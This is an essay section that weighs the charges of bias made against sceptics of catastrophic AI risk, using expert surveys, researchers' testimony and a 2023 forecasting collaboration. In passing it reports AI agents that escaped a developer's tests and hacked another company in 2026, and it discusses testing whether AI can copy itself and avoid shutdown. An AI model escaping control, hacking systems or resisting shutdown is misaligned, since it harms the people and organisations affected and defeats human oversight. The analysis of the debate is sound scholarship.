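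## Charges against skepticism about catastrophic AI risk

People who think AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe face debunking charges too. Their critics say they profit from AI, can't bear to think badly of their life's work, dismiss any idea that sounds like a film plot, or resemble people who deny established science.

### Salaries

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that many AI researchers and executives have a conflict of interest, because taking the danger seriously could bring regulation, delays or a ban. He quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He also compares the AI industry to tobacco companies that assured the public that cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies that dismissed worries about the climate.

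The debunking charge is that money has led sceptics to deceive themselves. The oil companies are a poor example of Sinclair's point, because Yampolskiy says they knew about the danger, and a company that hides a danger it knows about isn't sceptical of it.

If so, people who work in the AI industry should be less worried than similar people who don't. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

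| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated. But the difference was only about a quarter of the typical spread of answers, and fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so it could easily be chance. People in industry were less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time, although that opinion would suit their employers. The large difference was between safety researchers and everyone else.

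This is a weak test. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and academics may hope for industry jobs or grants. Fewer than a dozen respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Still, the results give the charge little support.

Sceptics can also reply that many of them have no stake in AI companies, while Amodei, who has an enormous one, warns of the danger. A financial stake is a good reason to discount an executive's assurance that his product is safe, since he would probably say so whether or not it was, but this doesn't apply to a historian or a professional forecaster who says the same thing.

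### A life's work

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, describes a different motive in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which argues that people could lose control of AI. He followed the argument but still felt good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". He thinks most people want to see themselves as good, so researchers who might have helped build something terrible will tend to dismiss the thought or look for reassuring arguments. He told TIME that it was "very challenging psychologically" to accept that his work might be catastrophic.

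When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

His story is evidence that the motive exists, but it doesn't show that the motive produced his earlier view. He had an ordinary reason for that view, because the AI systems in his laboratory were incompetent compared with people. He presumably wanted to think well of his work just as much in 2023 as in 2019, yet he changed his mind when the evidence changed. The wish may have delayed that change, but he can estimate the delay only by introspection, which is a poor way to detect bias.

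Someone might also suspect Bengio's present view, since it can be flattering to be the person who warns humanity. He accepts that biases probably still affect him, and asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty. But he also says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would like to be convinced there is no need to worry, which, if true, means his belief is at least not a convenient one.

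The other two winners of the 2018 award were Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton's estimate of the probability of catastrophe at about 50% and LeCun's at 0%. All three had the same reason to think well of neural networks, so that reason can't explain why they disagree. Their employers are also a doubtful explanation. LeCun gave his estimate while he worked for Meta, and Hinton had left Google, but Hinton said he left so that he could speak freely about the dangers, so he was already worried before he left.

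### What has never happened

Another charge is that sceptics reject the risk because it has no precedent or sounds absurd. Yampolskiy suspects that many researchers associate all talk of AI risk with Hollywood. He also quotes Russell's list of bad arguments from AI researchers, including the argument that machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will. Bengio points out that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction.

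Sceptics can answer by pointing to the poor record of doomsday prophets. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 predictions of unprecedented disaster come true. Someone who dismisses them all unread will be right 990 times, but she should still give each a 1% chance, which is a lot if the prediction is that everyone will die. She might also do better by reading them. If 50 of the predictions have a serious argument behind them, and those 50 include all 10 true ones, then each of the 50 has a 20% chance of being true.

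So the charge works against people who haven't looked at the arguments for catastrophe because the conclusion sounds silly, but not against people who have studied them and still think the probability is low.

### Denial of science

Yampolskiy compares scepticism about AI risk to the denial of climate change and other established science. He seems to be claiming that ignorance or self-interest leads sceptics, like other deniers, to reject a scientific consensus. He thinks people who deny that existing AI systems pose any risk are simply denialists. He uses "sceptics" for those who doubt that superintelligent AI is dangerous, because the evidence about it is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system.

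His own description undermines the comparison. He says sceptics reject the consensus of "the AI Safety community", but many people join that community because they already think the danger is serious. He acknowledges that most mainstream AI researchers have been sceptical, and replies that scientists don't settle facts by voting. That is true, but it applies equally to agreement within the safety community.

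There is no scientific consensus on catastrophic AI risk comparable to the one on human-caused climate change. Climate scientists can check their models against long temperature records. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so each estimate is a subjective judgment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, so probabilities may not always be the best way to express it. Experts' estimates range from 0% (LeCun) to nearly 100% (Yampolskiy).

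Experts do widely agree that the subject deserves attention. In Field's survey, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also said such risks are overstated. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports that 272 experts, who rated 24 risks in late 2025, expected AI's dangerous capabilities to cause some of the most severe harms over the next five years. Someone can accept all this and still think extinction very unlikely, without denying any established science.

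### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give perhaps the best-known case for a moderate view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new AI method has to become a useful product, and then organizations have to change how they work to use it. Hospitals, banks and power companies do this slowly because their mistakes can do serious damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think that this leaves time to find problems, and that people can keep control of powerful AI by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what it may do.

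A reader can assess Narayanan and Kapoor's argument without knowing anything about them. She can check how long hospitals take to adopt new software, and whether companies limit what their AI agents can do. She can also object that an AI system might do great harm inside the company that built it, before any hospital has bought it. The AI agents that hacked another company in 2026 escaped from a developer's own tests, so slow adoption elsewhere would not have stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better monitoring would have stopped them.

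Some skeptics about catastrophic AI risk may be attached to their view because they made their names by criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. Even if they are, that doesn't affect how fast hospitals change.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

One way to find out whether the two sides disagree because of ignorance or poor communication is to have them talk to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended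 some of the concerned group.

Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarize the other's view. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

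| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
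| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Even the small changes in their estimates had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because the public and governments were paying more attention to AI.

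Cruxes didn't help much either. One of the best was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theoretical arguments. The hacking incidents of 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again to see whether the sceptics have moved.

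The sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed mainly about how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came.

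These starting points could have causes that have little to do with AI. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within two years, where assuming slow change usually works. Safety researchers spend their careers on thought experiments about systems nobody has built. Each group may have carried a habit from its work into a question about the year 2100, where nobody knows how reliable either habit is. Both groups therefore have a reason to be less confident, but an onlooker can't tell from this which of them to believe.

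Rosenberg and colleagues also found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. They think this is probably more because people expect trusted peers to respond to good evidence than because of social pressure. Either way, the eleven opinions in each group aren't fully independent.

The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence of how divided experts are in general. It is also not unusual for such projects to change few minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had worked with their opponents, scholars reported a change of belief in only about 34% of answers. They reported no change in 24% and said it was complicated in 41%.

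### Have sceptics done the reading?

Field suggests another explanation for scepticism, that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Among his respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

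Reading about the risk may make people worry, but people who are already worried also read more about it, just as devout people tend to know more theology. Field gave respondents a short text, chosen at random from four, and found no clear effect on their opinions, though one short text is a weak test. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, which would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so sceptics can make the same charge against them.

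Yampolskiy says it is difficult for a "sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. He also proposes that impartial juries from outside the field weigh the evidence, because safety researchers like him have biases too. The nine superforecasters come fairly close to such a jury, and they remained unconvinced after doing the assigned reading and questioning experts.

### Forecasting records

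Believers can object that these forecasters have a bad record on AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'. The experts also put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%. Believers may infer from the experts' smaller error on the Olympiad that their extinction estimate was closer to the truth too.

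One question is little evidence, though, and people have often made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Yampolskiy himself credits early sceptics with correcting such hopes. Late in 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, said that progress was somewhat slower than that scenario had described, and moved his own forecast of general AI to around 2030. So progress on a particular test can be faster than people expect while general AI arrives later than some predicted.

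Even if sceptics forecast AI capabilities perfectly, most of the disagreement would remain. In the 2023 project, both groups thought that very powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics' medians imply about a 0.13% chance of catastrophe once it exists, and the concerned group's imply about 23%. These figures are rough because the medians may come from different people. Making the sceptics certain that powerful AI is coming would therefore raise their estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

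Their mistake about the Olympiad is still relevant to the risk. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it, so a sceptic who relied on having that time should become more worried. The mistake is also weak evidence against the assumption that the world changes slowly. But nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so forecasters' success on other questions can only be indirect evidence of how well they can predict it.

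### Comparing the two sets of charges

Several of the charges can be made against either side. Sceptics may want to protect their salaries, and believers may want grants or favourable regulation. A researcher can enjoy thinking of herself as a builder of useful things or as someone who sees a danger that others miss. Films can make an AI takeover seem vivid or ridiculous. The comparisons with doomsday prophets and tobacco companies are weaker still, because each is only a resemblance until someone shows that the same cause is at work.

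Two charges have better support. One is that the safety community is self-selected, which is a reason not to judge a view by how many safety researchers hold it. The other is that superforecasters assume slow change, which is a reason to distrust their forecasts of how fast AI will improve. The 2023 project documented this assumption, and it may help to explain their mistake about the Olympiad. Neither charge does much to weaken either group's arguments.

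Better evidence would come from following people over time. Suppose researchers ask several hundred doctoral students for the probability of an AI catastrophe, then ask again three years later. Here are some invented results:

| Where they went | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 10% | 4% |
| Safety organizations | 20% | 30% |
| Neither | 12% | 12% |

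The gap between the first two groups was 10 points before anyone took a job and later grew to 26. As with the students at Oxford and Harvard, the extra 16 points might come from the people around the new employees or from what the employees learned. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers could ask everyone to predict particular events, such as whether the next generation of AI systems will evade a certain safety test. If both groups of employees predicted such events no better than the students who took neither kind of job, that would be some reason to think that their new colleagues had changed their opinions without making them better informed.
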